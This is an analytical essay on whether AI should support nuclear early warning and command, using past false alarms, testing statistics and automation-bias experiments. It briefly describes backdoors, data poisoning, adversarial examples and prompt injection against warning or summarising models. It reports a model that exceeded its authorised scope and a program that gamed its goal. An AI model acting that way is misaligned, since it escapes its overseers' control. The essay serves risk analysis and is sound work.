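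Satellites and radars are independent because of the physics of their sensors, but engineers can lose that independence in the software. If one learned model processes the data from both, a flaw in its training could produce an error on both channels at once. The model might also read a faint radar return as a missile because the satellite data had already suggested one. Data fusion is supposed to work this way, interpreting each piece of evidence in light of the others, but an officer would be wrong to count a satellite track and a radar track from such a model as two confirmations.

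In principle, a fusion model could handle this better than people do, by learning how often the two sensors err together and giving their agreement less weight as a result. But it would need many examples of joint false alarms to learn that, and very few exist.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. How this technology affects the confirmation of warnings will depend on whether officers still receive each sensor's data by a separate route.

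### 1979 and 1980: faults behind the sensors

Information that arrived by separate routes exposed the best-documented American false alarms. On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack, meant for testing, appeared on NORAD's live warning display. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was simulated, so they began the procedures for a mass raid. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) includes the explanation that Secretary of Defense Harold Brown sent to President Carter.

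The attack also appeared on displays at the Pentagon, its alternate command centre and Strategic Air Command (SAC), STRATCOM's predecessor. All four command posts were showing the output of one computer system, so their agreement was no stronger evidence of an attack than a single alarm. But because the warning appeared at all four, it did not look like a local glitch, as Wright (2015) notes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

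SAC and the Pentagon also received some data directly from the sensors. Within a minute, officers there noticed that this data did not match NORAD's display, which showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The radars were working normally and had detected no missiles, and the satellites had detected no launches. Brown says officers conclusively judged the threat false in under six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight.

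In the meantime, ten fighters took off, and the President's airborne command post took off without him aboard. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered increased alert measures for any nuclear forces. Brown's account is probably the better evidence because he wrote it for the President within two weeks, although he also had a motive to reassure him.

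A learned classifier reading the same feed would probably have made this alarm more convincing. No one has recordings of a real nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train a model partly on simulations, and the test data simulated the kind of attack the model was supposed to recognise. Software that compared the display with the raw sensor data would have helped, but a simple written rule could make that comparison. In response, NORAD moved testing to a separate site, at a cost of $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could replicate the exact failure.

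A chip that cost less than 50 cents caused the alarms of June 1980. NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June the chip, which was in the communications equipment, began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

SAC's display showed 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200, and its duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display later showed 2,020. The Pentagon's display showed 200, then 220 that had supposedly already landed. Hart and Goldwater found that officers everywhere concluded within minutes that the data was wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and they differed from one command post to another.

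NORAD changed its software to detect the fault if it recurred. Three days later, while its staff were trying to reproduce the fault, false missiles appeared again. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown admitted to Carter that the new software had not identified the error immediately. SAC's crews started their engines a second time. NORAD's staff could not see the false numbers that appeared at the other posts, because their own screens received data by a different route. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software.

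A model trained to spot unusual messages might have flagged this fault, but engineers got much the same protection from ordinary error-checking codes and from software that compared each outgoing message with the data behind it. Officers recognised the fault because the numbers were absurd and inconsistent. A language model used to summarise them might have hidden those signs by producing a coherent account of an attack.

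Hart and Goldwater insist that the United States was nowhere near starting a nuclear war that June. GAO testified four years after its report that the false warnings had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgements are compatible, because starting bomber engines on a false alarm is premature but many steps short of an attack.

The best-known story from this period comes from the memoir of Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense. According to Gates, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, got a phone call at three in the morning saying that 2,200 missiles were coming, and was a minute from calling the President when another call reported a false alarm. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. Whichever date is right, the story is weaker evidence than Brown's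 memos.

### 1983 and 1995: sunlight and a research rocket

Sensors can also cause the error. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) describes a call he received at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, when he was Brzezinski's military assistant. One of three West Coast radars had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile towards the sea off Oregon. Hart and Goldwater identify the object as an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought remained.

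The most famous sensor error happened in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983, weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. The satellite warning system reported, with its highest level of confidence, that the United States had launched five Minuteman missiles. The usual explanation is that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The public record is much thinner than for the American alarms, and relies heavily on interviews that Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, gave years later.

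Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. He doubted that the new system was reliable and reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

Petrov's reasoning fits Bayes' rule well. Suppose only 1 surprise attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while most false alarms would show only a few. The likelihood ratio in the invented example then drops from about 10,000 to about 100, and the probability of an attack falls from 1% to about 0.01%. Petrov drew on knowledge of American strategy that the satellite data did not contain. The same reasoning would have misled him if the United States had launched a few missiles by accident or ordered a small strike. He also had no authority to launch missiles, so nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if he had reported an attack.

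Of the four cases, a learned classifier could help most in this one, because the system misread a natural signal. With enough recordings of sunlit clouds, a model could learn to reject them. But new sensors keep detecting things their designers did not expect. In 1960 an American warning radar in Greenland detected echoes from the Moon, which led to a report of a missile attack. A model trained before the first such echo or cloud reflection was recorded might have made the same mistake and given the false alarm a high score.

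In 1995 the sensor was right. On 25 January, scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights, and a Russian radar detected it. Its early flight resembled that of a Trident missile from an American submarine. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin and activated the briefcase that connects the Russian president to his nuclear forces. Officers tracked the rocket until they could see that it was not heading for Russia. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. (Archival evidence on this case is also scarce, and analysts disagree about how seriously the Russian leadership took the warning.)

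A classifier might have distinguished the research rocket from a Trident if its training data had included similar rockets. Without them, it could easily have matched the track to the most similar missile in that data. Software that checked each new track against an up-to-date list of announced launches would have been more useful than either classifier.

In March 1980, a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands set off one of the four American threat assessment conferences. Odom (1980) explains in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the area where one missile might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A model that labelled this object "missile" would have been correct, but officers would still have had to work out where it was going and why. GAO expected radars to produce more false launch reports because "no system can be built to cover all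 exceptions".

### How much better classification could help

Agahi argues for using AI here. In 2024, Northrop Grumman, a defence company, was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile, in order to reduce false tracks. Other software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for odd readings that point to a faulty sensor.

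The arithmetic supports her. In the invented example, a tenfold cut in the false-alarm rate raises the probability of an attack after one alarm from 1% to about 9%, and a hundredfold cut raises it to 50%. No improvement in detection could raise it nearly as much. A better classifier would also spare officers some of the routine conferences that took up much of their time in 1979 and 1980. These gains depend on the false-alarm rate being lower in actual use, which is hard to prove for events this rare.

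People don't always stop a false alarm quickly either. On 3 June 1980 the alert lasted 33 minutes, although the sensors had shown nothing from the start. The officer in charge at the Pentagon called the threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but the conference set off further precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. On 6 June, SAC took 17 minutes to stand down from an alert caused by a fault that NORAD was already investigating.

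Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer, and that it could reduce accidents and give leaders more time in a nuclear crisis. They also warn that automated systems can't adapt to context as flexibly as people can. The false alarms support both points. Software could have caught the faulty chip sooner, but recognizing that a five-missile attack was implausible required some understanding of American strategy.

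In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter he was confident that human safeguards would catch every false alert, whatever its cause. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, had already written after the 1979 alarm of a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". Shulman's worry was better founded, because the officers had made their judgements in peacetime, when a sudden Soviet attack was hard to believe. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks they might have reacted more dangerously if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis.

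In the autumn of 1979, Odom objected to a new option in the nuclear war plan for launching missiles while under attack. He thought the sensors and computers could not reliably show whether the government's land-based missiles were being attacked (National Security Archive, 2019). Better sensors and software have since weakened that objection, but they can't remove it. Even in the invented example, where two excellent detectors fail independently, one in every hundred launches ordered because both alarms sounded would respond to an attack that had not happened.

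## Why learned models are hard to test and can be deceived

The false-alarm calculations took the detector's error rates as given. Engineers would have to measure those rates for a real detector, but nobody has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack, so they can't train or test a model on real examples of the event it is supposed to detect. They do have recordings of missile tests, space launches and exercises, and of many years of uneventful days. Saltini expects that most of the training data for a warning model would have to be synthetic, meaning computer-generated.

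The shortage is worse for models that give advice. Engineers can use physics to simulate a missile's heat and flight path, then check the simulation against real launches. They have no such check for a simulation of what a foreign leader would do in a crisis. Falcone thinks developers would probably train such models on wargames, and he gives several reasons to distrust the result. A game may not reproduce the moral weight of a decision to use nuclear weapons. The officers who play the enemy may misjudge how its leaders think, or may not be free to act on what they know. In Millennium Challenge 2002, an American wargame about a conflict in the Middle East, Lieutenant General Paul Van Riper, playing the enemy, devastated the American side with unconventional tactics. The organisers reset the game and, according to a press report that Falcone quotes, scripted the next round almost entirely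 so that the United States would win.

Falcone also cites a study of 26 strategic wargames in which players used nuclear weapons twice. No President used them in the real crises of the Cold War. A model that learned from those games would treat nuclear use as something that happens in about one crisis in 13. (The people who design such games may steer them towards the nuclear question because they want to study it, which would make the sample even less typical.)

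A related problem, which better data would not solve, is that developers must give a model a goal that a computer can measure. Falcone mentions a Tetris program that learned to pause the game rather than lose. In his nuclear example, engineers tell a model to maximise second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after an attack. The model could score well with a plan to hit military sites or a plan to hit cities, but a given President might want only one of them.

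### When use stops resembling training

Distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers trained a model on and the conditions it meets in use. Suppose they train a missile classifier on satellite recordings of test launches, most of which happen one at a time, in peacetime, from a few known ranges. The model has no built-in definition of a missile, so it learns whatever patterns separate launches from everything else in the recordings. One such pattern may be a single hot point in a familiar place against a quiet background.

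Then a conventional war starts between two nuclear powers. Fuel depots burn, many short-range rockets take off, and one of the satellites stops transmitting. The model might label a volley of conventional rockets as the start of a nuclear attack, or dismiss a real launch from a forest road where it has never seen one. In Saltini's imagined false alarm of 2029, some people blame a similarly unusual situation, a submarine drill combined with odd atmospheric conditions.

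An average test score can hide the problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model gives a false alarm on 1 quiet day in 10,000 but on 1 day in 10 during a large conventional war. If 1 in every 1,000 test days resembles wartime, the overall false-alarm rate is:

0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0002

The test report would show about one false alarm in 5,000 days, but once a war begins, the rate is one in 10 days. The likelihood ratio of an alarm falls from about 10,000 on a quiet day to about 10 in wartime, when officers have the most reason to fear an attack.

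Engineers can retrain a model when conditions change slowly, for instance after a new satellite enters service, but they can't retrain it for the first day of a war because they have no recordings of that day.

### Eighty-two years without a false alarm

Even if conditions never changed, ordinary testing would take far too long. Let p be the chance of a false alarm on any one day. If the days are independent, the chance of n clean days in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that would still produce such a clean run 5% of the time, set:

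(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p this gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After n trials with no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, provided the trials were independent and representative of real use.

To show a rate below one false alarm in 10,000 days, which is the rate of the invented detector in the previous section, engineers would need about 30,000 clean days, or 82 years. One false alarm during the test would lengthen it considerably:

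| False-alarm rate to demonstrate | Length of test with no false alarms | Length of test with one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 days | 8 years | 13 years |
| Below 1 in 10,000 days | 82 years | 130 years |
| Below 1 in 100,000 days | 820 years | 1,300 years |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 days | 8,200 years | 13,000 years |

Developers of driverless cars face a milder version of this problem. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) treats it as well known that operational testing alone cannot make a convincing case for "ultra-high reliability". Engineers can combine test results with other evidence, but for very low failure rates that evidence must already justify strong confidence. Reviewers can get some of that confidence by reading the code of rule-based software, but they have much less to read in a learned model.

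Engineers could shorten the wait, but the methods don't fully meet the rule's conditions. Running the model on data from ten satellites would give ten times as many sensor-days, but the satellites observe the same sun and weather, and one flaw in the model would affect all ten. Replaying stored data is quicker, but a 50-year archive holds only about 18,000 days, which at best would support a claim of fewer than one false alarm in 6,000 days. The engineers would also have to keep all those days out of the training data, and the older recordings would come from sensors unlike the current ones.

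Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, examine what an assessor can conclude when test runs may not be independent, using nuclear power plants and driverless cars as examples. They find that someone who starts with too little confidence in a system will eventually have even less, however well the tests go. In some scenarios, a record with no failures justifies less confidence than a record with a few. This sounds absurd, but a long clean run could mean either that the system is reliable or that the tests were near copies of each other and kept missing the same flaw. A few failures at least suggest that the tests varied. (They also find that assuming independence is sometimes the cautious choice.)

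Simulation avoids the long wait for real data, since a computer can generate a million days of sensor data in far less time. It is also the only way to rehearse some situations, such as hundreds of simultaneous launches or the loss of half the radars. Simulation is good at finding faults, because a model that fails on a realistic simulated attack shows engineers a problem they need to fix.

Passing a simulated test is much weaker evidence than failing one. A million simulated days without a false alarm show that the false-alarm rate is below about 3 in a million days, but only in the simulation. Programmers building that simulation before 1960 would have had to think of including radar echoes from the Moon. If the same simulator produced both the training and test data, any mistake in how it represents a missile launch would appear in both, and the model would score well by reproducing the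 mistake.

### Misleading a model on purpose

The rule of three holds only if the test days are a fair sample of future days. An adversary trying to fool the model can choose a situation that the tests left out. Thirty thousand test days without an error are therefore weak evidence that the model can withstand deliberate deception.

An adversary could deceive a learned model with an adversarial example, an input designed to cause an error. Falcone describes an experiment in which a leading image classifier labelled a picture that looked like television static as a lion, with 99.99% confidence. He adds that an attacker doesn't need access to the model or its data. The experiment used digital images, though, and it would be much harder to control what an infrared satellite detects from orbit. Decoys also fool people and rule-based software, so the added risk from a learned model is that it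 may fail on inputs that no human would find confusing.

Few governments would want to fake a nuclear attack on the United States, since it might retaliate against them. They would have more reason to hide a real launch, or to cause so many small errors that officers stopped trusting the system. But a third party that wanted two other countries to fight might have a motive to fake an attack.

Attackers can also corrupt the training examples or their labels so that the model learns the wrong patterns, which is called data poisoning. Saltini warns that a single altered data point can compromise a system, though this is probably true only in special cases. The Federation of American Scientists' memo describes a more worrying possibility called a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. A model with a backdoor could pass every ordinary test because none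 of them contained the trigger. Adversaries can also shape some of the training data without breaking into any system, because American sensors record foreign missile tests and foreign governments decide how to conduct them.

An adversary could also tamper with a system's supply chain, which includes its chips, software libraries, ready-made models and contractors. Keeping NC3 computers off the internet reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) cite Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges even though their control systems were not connected to outside networks. They advise NC3 designers to assume that someone has already broken in.

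Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document change what the model does with it. A tool built to summarise foreign intelligence would process text that adversaries wrote.

Public evidence about defences is limited and getting old. In 2019 Falcone quoted Paul Scharre's judgement that there was "no known way of fully inoculating algorithms" against adversarial examples. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, concluded that methods for making models more robust were not mature enough to guarantee reliable performance. Both judgements predate several generations of models, and neither rests on tests of a nuclear system, so they can't show how well a defence would work in 2026. But whoever wants to install a model bears the burden of proof, and no known public test results would meet it for a nuclear warning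 system.

Some defences also depend on knowing that an attack has happened. Wehsener and colleagues ran a tabletop exercise for the State Department with AI researchers and policy specialists. When players suspected that data had been poisoned, some proposed going back to the last dataset they trusted, but others asked whether anyone could do that.

### Confident answers without reasons

When NORAD's computers falsely reported incoming missiles in June 1980, engineers traced the fault to one chip. If a neural network made a similar error, they would have to examine millions or billions of numbers, none of which is wrong by itself. They could add the failed case to the training data and retrain the model, but it would be hard to show that they had removed the cause of the error rather than corrected only that case. Conventional systems can also be hard to diagnose, and nobody managed to reproduce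 the exact failure of 1979, but engineers can read conventional code line by line if they have enough time.

Officials who demand "explainable" AI may not get what they expect. Wehsener and colleagues found that the researchers in their exercise used the word for technical methods that expose part of a model's workings, while policymakers often meant that an expert could tell them why the model reached its conclusion. A heat map showing which pixels in an image influenced the label "missile" would meet the researchers' definition but would not tell a general whether to believe the label.

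A model's confidence score is a poor substitute for an explanation. A classifier is well calibrated if, of all the tracks it scores at 99% likely to be missiles, about 99% are missiles. Engineers can check calibration only on the data they have, and it can fail when the distribution shifts. A simple classifier with two labels, "missile" and "not missile", must also divide its confidence between them. Unless engineers add a way to flag unfamiliar inputs, it can give a high score to something unlike anything in its training data, as the lion experiment showed.

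Language models can invent things outright. Developers train them to continue text in a plausible way, and a plausible sentence may be false. The Federation's memo calls this confabulation, and others call it hallucination. In a crisis, a summary might cite a radar report that does not exist, in the same even tone as the true sentences around it. An officer could catch this by checking every claim against its source, but that would use up much of the time the summary was supposed to save. The memo recommends measuring how often a model confabulates on data like the data it would handle in service, because public tests may not reflect this. (Whether such models give stable advice in a crisis is a separate matter, which researchers have tested with simulations.)

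### An updated model needs new evidence

Retraining can change a model's behaviour anywhere, including on tasks where nobody wanted a change. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, shelved the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, and had sometimes gone ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* adds that it was better than earlier models at completing difficult tasks unaided, but had regressed in two areas compared with its predecessor. The case shows that a developer can improve a model overall and still make it less safe in particular respects, and that testing the new version can reveal this. It doesn't show how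 a missile classifier would behave, since the model was meant for ChatGPT and for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

If engineers retrain a warning model in the tenth year of an 82-year test, most of the evidence is about the old version, and they can't simply count those ten years towards the new model's record. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) partly addresses this problem with a method for calculating how much new testing an updated system needs, given how confident the assessor is about the relationship between the old and new failure rates. The method also applies when an unchanged system moves to a new environment. The stronger the assessor's reasons for believing that the new version is at least as good as the old one, the less new testing it needs, but that belief is hard to justify for a learned model.

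Updates to conventional software can also fall short. The software that NORAD added in June 1980 to catch the faulty chip's errors did not identify them immediately when they recurred. Still, engineers can usually see which lines of conventional code changed and focus their tests there. They can't avoid updating a learned model, because adversaries will build new missiles and the military will replace its sensors. If the model stays the same, it will gradually become outdated, and its past test results will no longer reflect the conditions it monitors.

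### Proposed remedies

Saltini's report suggests scoring each use of AI in nuclear command on two scales. One covers the technology, including its transparency, performance and tendency to produce confident errors. The other covers where the military would use it and how much it could do without supervision. She rates monitoring equipment health as low impact, analysing sensor data as moderate, suggesting courses of action in a crisis as high, and autonomous retaliation as very high. Nobody proposes to test every use as strictly as a launch system.

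This would let a department approve a maintenance tool quickly and take longer to examine one that gives advice in a crisis. But the categories are open to dispute. The Federation's memo puts early warning among the highest-stakes uses. Saltini's scale rates sensor analysis as only moderate, even though a sensor model causes the war in her own scenario. She notes that specialised image models can be high-risk in the wrong place, but her framework doesn't yet have a rule for combining the scores. A low-rated tool may also feed data to a high-rated one, so an assessment should trace the data to the decision it ultimately informs.

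The memo proposes a standard framework for these assessments, with tests that include simulated attacks on the model and operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. The Pentagon's chief AI office and STRATCOM would lead its use. STRATCOM knows best how officers would use a tool, but it would also be the customer, and a command that has waited years for new software has reason to want the tool to pass. An outside team with the authority to fail a system would be more credible. The objection is that the testers would need some of the most sensitive data the government holds. The government could address this with a small team that has security clearances and reports to someone other than STRATCOM, although it might struggle to recruit people who know modern AI well.

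Saltini would go further and have the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) test their systems in a shared laboratory. Any of them seems unlikely to bring a real warning model, because the others could use its weaknesses to defeat it. Participants in the State Department exercise thought that better testing by adversaries would make everyone safer, but worried that sharing too much about American methods would help those adversaries improve their own systems. Agreement on general test standards seems more realistic than joint tests.

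Red teams, groups of testers who try to break a system as an adversary would, can find flaws but can't prove that none remain, however large their budget. One technical participant in the exercise argued that "we will not be able to certify our way to AI Safety". Records of where training data came from help detect tampering but can't make the data representative.

Because testing can miss flaws in a learned model, it is important to choose a role in which an undetected flaw would do less damage. Another technical participant distinguished between using a model to suggest hypotheses and using it to verify them. When a classifier flags a track for officers to examine, they still need other evidence before they believe it, but they may stop looking if they treat its output as confirmation. Using a model only for suggestions is easier to defend, but it saves less time. No technical design can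 guarantee that officers would keep to that use when they have only minutes.

The military could also run a new model in the background for years, recording its alarms without showing them to the officers on duty. This would show how the model performs in daily operation, at little risk, but not how it would perform in a nuclear war. A few quiet years would also leave engineers near the top row of the table. Some players in the exercise were not comfortable relying on their AI systems but wanted to keep them running during the crisis to measure their accuracy. That would yield rare and valuable data, but only if the people making decisions could not see the output.

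Saltini's most drastic proposal is a moratorium. In her article, she asks all nine nuclear-armed states to keep neural networks out of critical NC3 functions, and suggests that the five recognised nuclear powers begin discussing this at Non-Proliferation Treaty meetings. In her report, she proposes a narrower moratorium, covering advanced models such as language models in the functions where errors would do the most harm. Her precedent is the 1992 American moratorium on nuclear testing, which pushed weapons scientists towards computer simulation and made it easier for the United States to support a test-ban treaty.

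She expects governments to object that they would lose a technological advantage under a moratorium, and replies that pursuing this advantage could lead them to install systems too early. That is a reasonable answer to concerns about a race, but it doesn't address the safety argument for adoption. Falcone wants these models partly because they could reduce false alarms, and a ban would remove that benefit along with the risk. The comparison with nuclear testing is also weak because a moratorium on these models would be harder to verify. Instruments in other countries can detect an underground nuclear explosion, but no foreign government can tell from outside whether a classified computer runs a neural network.

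Much depends on when the moratorium would end. Saltini first says in her article that it should last until the technology is "fully explainable", which may never happen and is a standard no human officer could meet either. Later she would accept either robust criteria for using neural networks or substantial improvements in interpretability and reliability. This later condition is more workable, and the United States could adopt it alone, function by function. Officials would still have to write the criteria. Fully demonstrating a very low false-alarm rate in service would take longer than the system's life, so they would have to decide how much simulation, inspection and limited operation to accept instead.

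## What human oversight can and cannot catch

If testing can't show that a learned model is reliable enough, the usual fallback is to require a person to make the decision. This stops a machine from launching weapons on its own. It protects much less against false beliefs that a machine helped create, because the person may see only what software has selected, ranked and summarised.

Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, also worries about software outside the formal nuclear system. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many intelligence and conventional systems feed or could feed into them. In 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3, but he thought indirect use was all but certain. A language model might summarise reports for a conventional planner,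 whose assessment then goes into a nuclear briefing with no mention of the model. Senior officers reading the briefing would have no reason to look for the kinds of errors such models make.

### One error on its way to the President

Suppose a satellite records sunlight glinting off high cloud over the Atlantic, and a classifier labels it a submarine-launched missile. The table follows this hypothetical error through the chain.

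| Stage | How the error grows | Who could catch it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor processing | The classifier gives the track a score of 97% and filters out the flicker that would reveal a reflection | A satellite operator, by opening the unfiltered recording |
| Data fusion | Software links the track to some space debris on radar and predicts an impact near Washington | A radar crew, by reporting on a separate line that they see no missile |
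| Intelligence summary | A language model leads with a report of a submarine leaving port and omits a later one that it turned back | An analyst, by searching the original reports for evidence against an attack |
| Attack assessment | Staff treat the fused track and the summary as two confirmations, and the commander reports high confidence | The commander, by asking whether both rest on the same satellite track |
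| Strike options | A planning tool ranks the options that suit a submarine attack | A planner, by asking what the ranking assumes |
| Briefing | The President hears "high confidence" and sees a short list of options | The President, by asking what evidence points the other way |

People have the best chance of catching an error early, while they can still check the raw data. By the time the President is briefed, perhaps nobody on the call has seen that data, and a question from the President helps only if someone lower down has kept the contrary evidence.

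Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose mapping such sequences with event trees, which regulators use to assess nuclear power plants. Each branch represents a check that may succeed or fail. The probability that an error gets past four checks is:

P(all miss) = P(1 misses) × P(2 misses | 1 missed) × P(3 misses | 1 and 2 missed) × P(4 misses | 1, 2 and 3 missed)

If four people each catch 90% of errors and their mistakes are independent, 1 error in 10,000 gets past all of them. But people who know that a colleague has already accepted a track may check it less carefully. If the last three each catch only half the errors that reach them, 1 error in 80 gets past all four (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

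Saltini and Pan suggest that governments could agree to keep the risk of an accidental launch below, for example, 1 in 10 million a year. If software produced ten false threats a year, the checks would have to let through fewer than 1 in 100 million of them. No experiment could demonstrate that, and Saltini and Pan concede that these methods handle human and organisational factors poorly. They think trying to demonstrate it would be worthwhile even if the attempt failed, because the failure would show how little a pledge of human control guarantees. An event tree is probably most useful for finding checks that depend on each other in ways that are not obvious.

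### Too much trust, and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. It can lead someone to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

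*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives as an example of aversion the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. An officer in a nuclear crisis could similarly dismiss a model's correct report that a track is harmless, so teaching officers to be more suspicious of models doesn't always improve safety.

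A more reliable model can also make its users worse at checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. Operators of a warning model that had been right every day for ten years would have little reason to keep checking it.

### An experiment with 9,000 adults

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how knowledge of AI affects people's willingness to take its advice. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. The samples were nationally representative except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

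Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, based on features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to answer and some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice from a supposed team member and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was correct. In control rounds, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

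The main measure was how often people switched answers. An index of knowledge, familiarity and experience measured their AI background. With AI advice, the predicted switching rate was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time on AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

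The main analysis, however, counts switches that corrected a mistake together with switches that created one, so it doesn't isolate automation bias. A separate analysis of accuracy is more informative. It looked at people who had done badly during practice and had changed their answers on an algorithm's advice. The share of those changes that corrected a mistake, rather than creating one, rose with AI background from about 50% to nearly 70%.

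There is little evidence about people at the top of the scale, because only 25 of roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The background index and the other measured traits explained very little of the variation in who switched. The participants were members of the public looking at pictures with nothing at stake. Horowitz and Kahn chose a task that fairly junior personnel would do, so the results are weak evidence of how a general would assess a possible nuclear attack.

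### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. They focused on the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public, counting rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

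The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and concludes that both groups were more prone to aversion than to bias. That conclusion looks doubtful, because the percentages appear to include rounds where the advice matched the cadet's first answer. They are based on 516 rounds, close to the roughly 524 easy rounds with AI advice that the design should have produced for the cadets. If such rounds are included, a cadet who was right, received correct advice and kept the answer would count as rejecting the advice. Cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right, so most of the 44.4% may be such cases. Kahn and colleagues themselves note that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the system.

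The cadets' result on wrong advice is encouraging, but the reason for it is unclear. The cadets knew more about AI than the public participants, did better in practice, and took part three years later. AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, which weakens the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets. Military training may have protected them, but the experiment can't isolate its effect.

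Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, and it would usually be sensible. In the experiment, though, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Officers told that a nuclear warning model has passed extensive tests could be in a similar position.

Both experiments probably understate the problem for warning officers. Participants recorded their own answers before seeing the advice, but an officer may see a model's label first. Neither study measured errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues want similar tests with mid-career and senior officers, whose habits may differ from cadets'.

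### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has misclassified friendly aircraft in combat. On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. In another incident it classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the pilot was killed.

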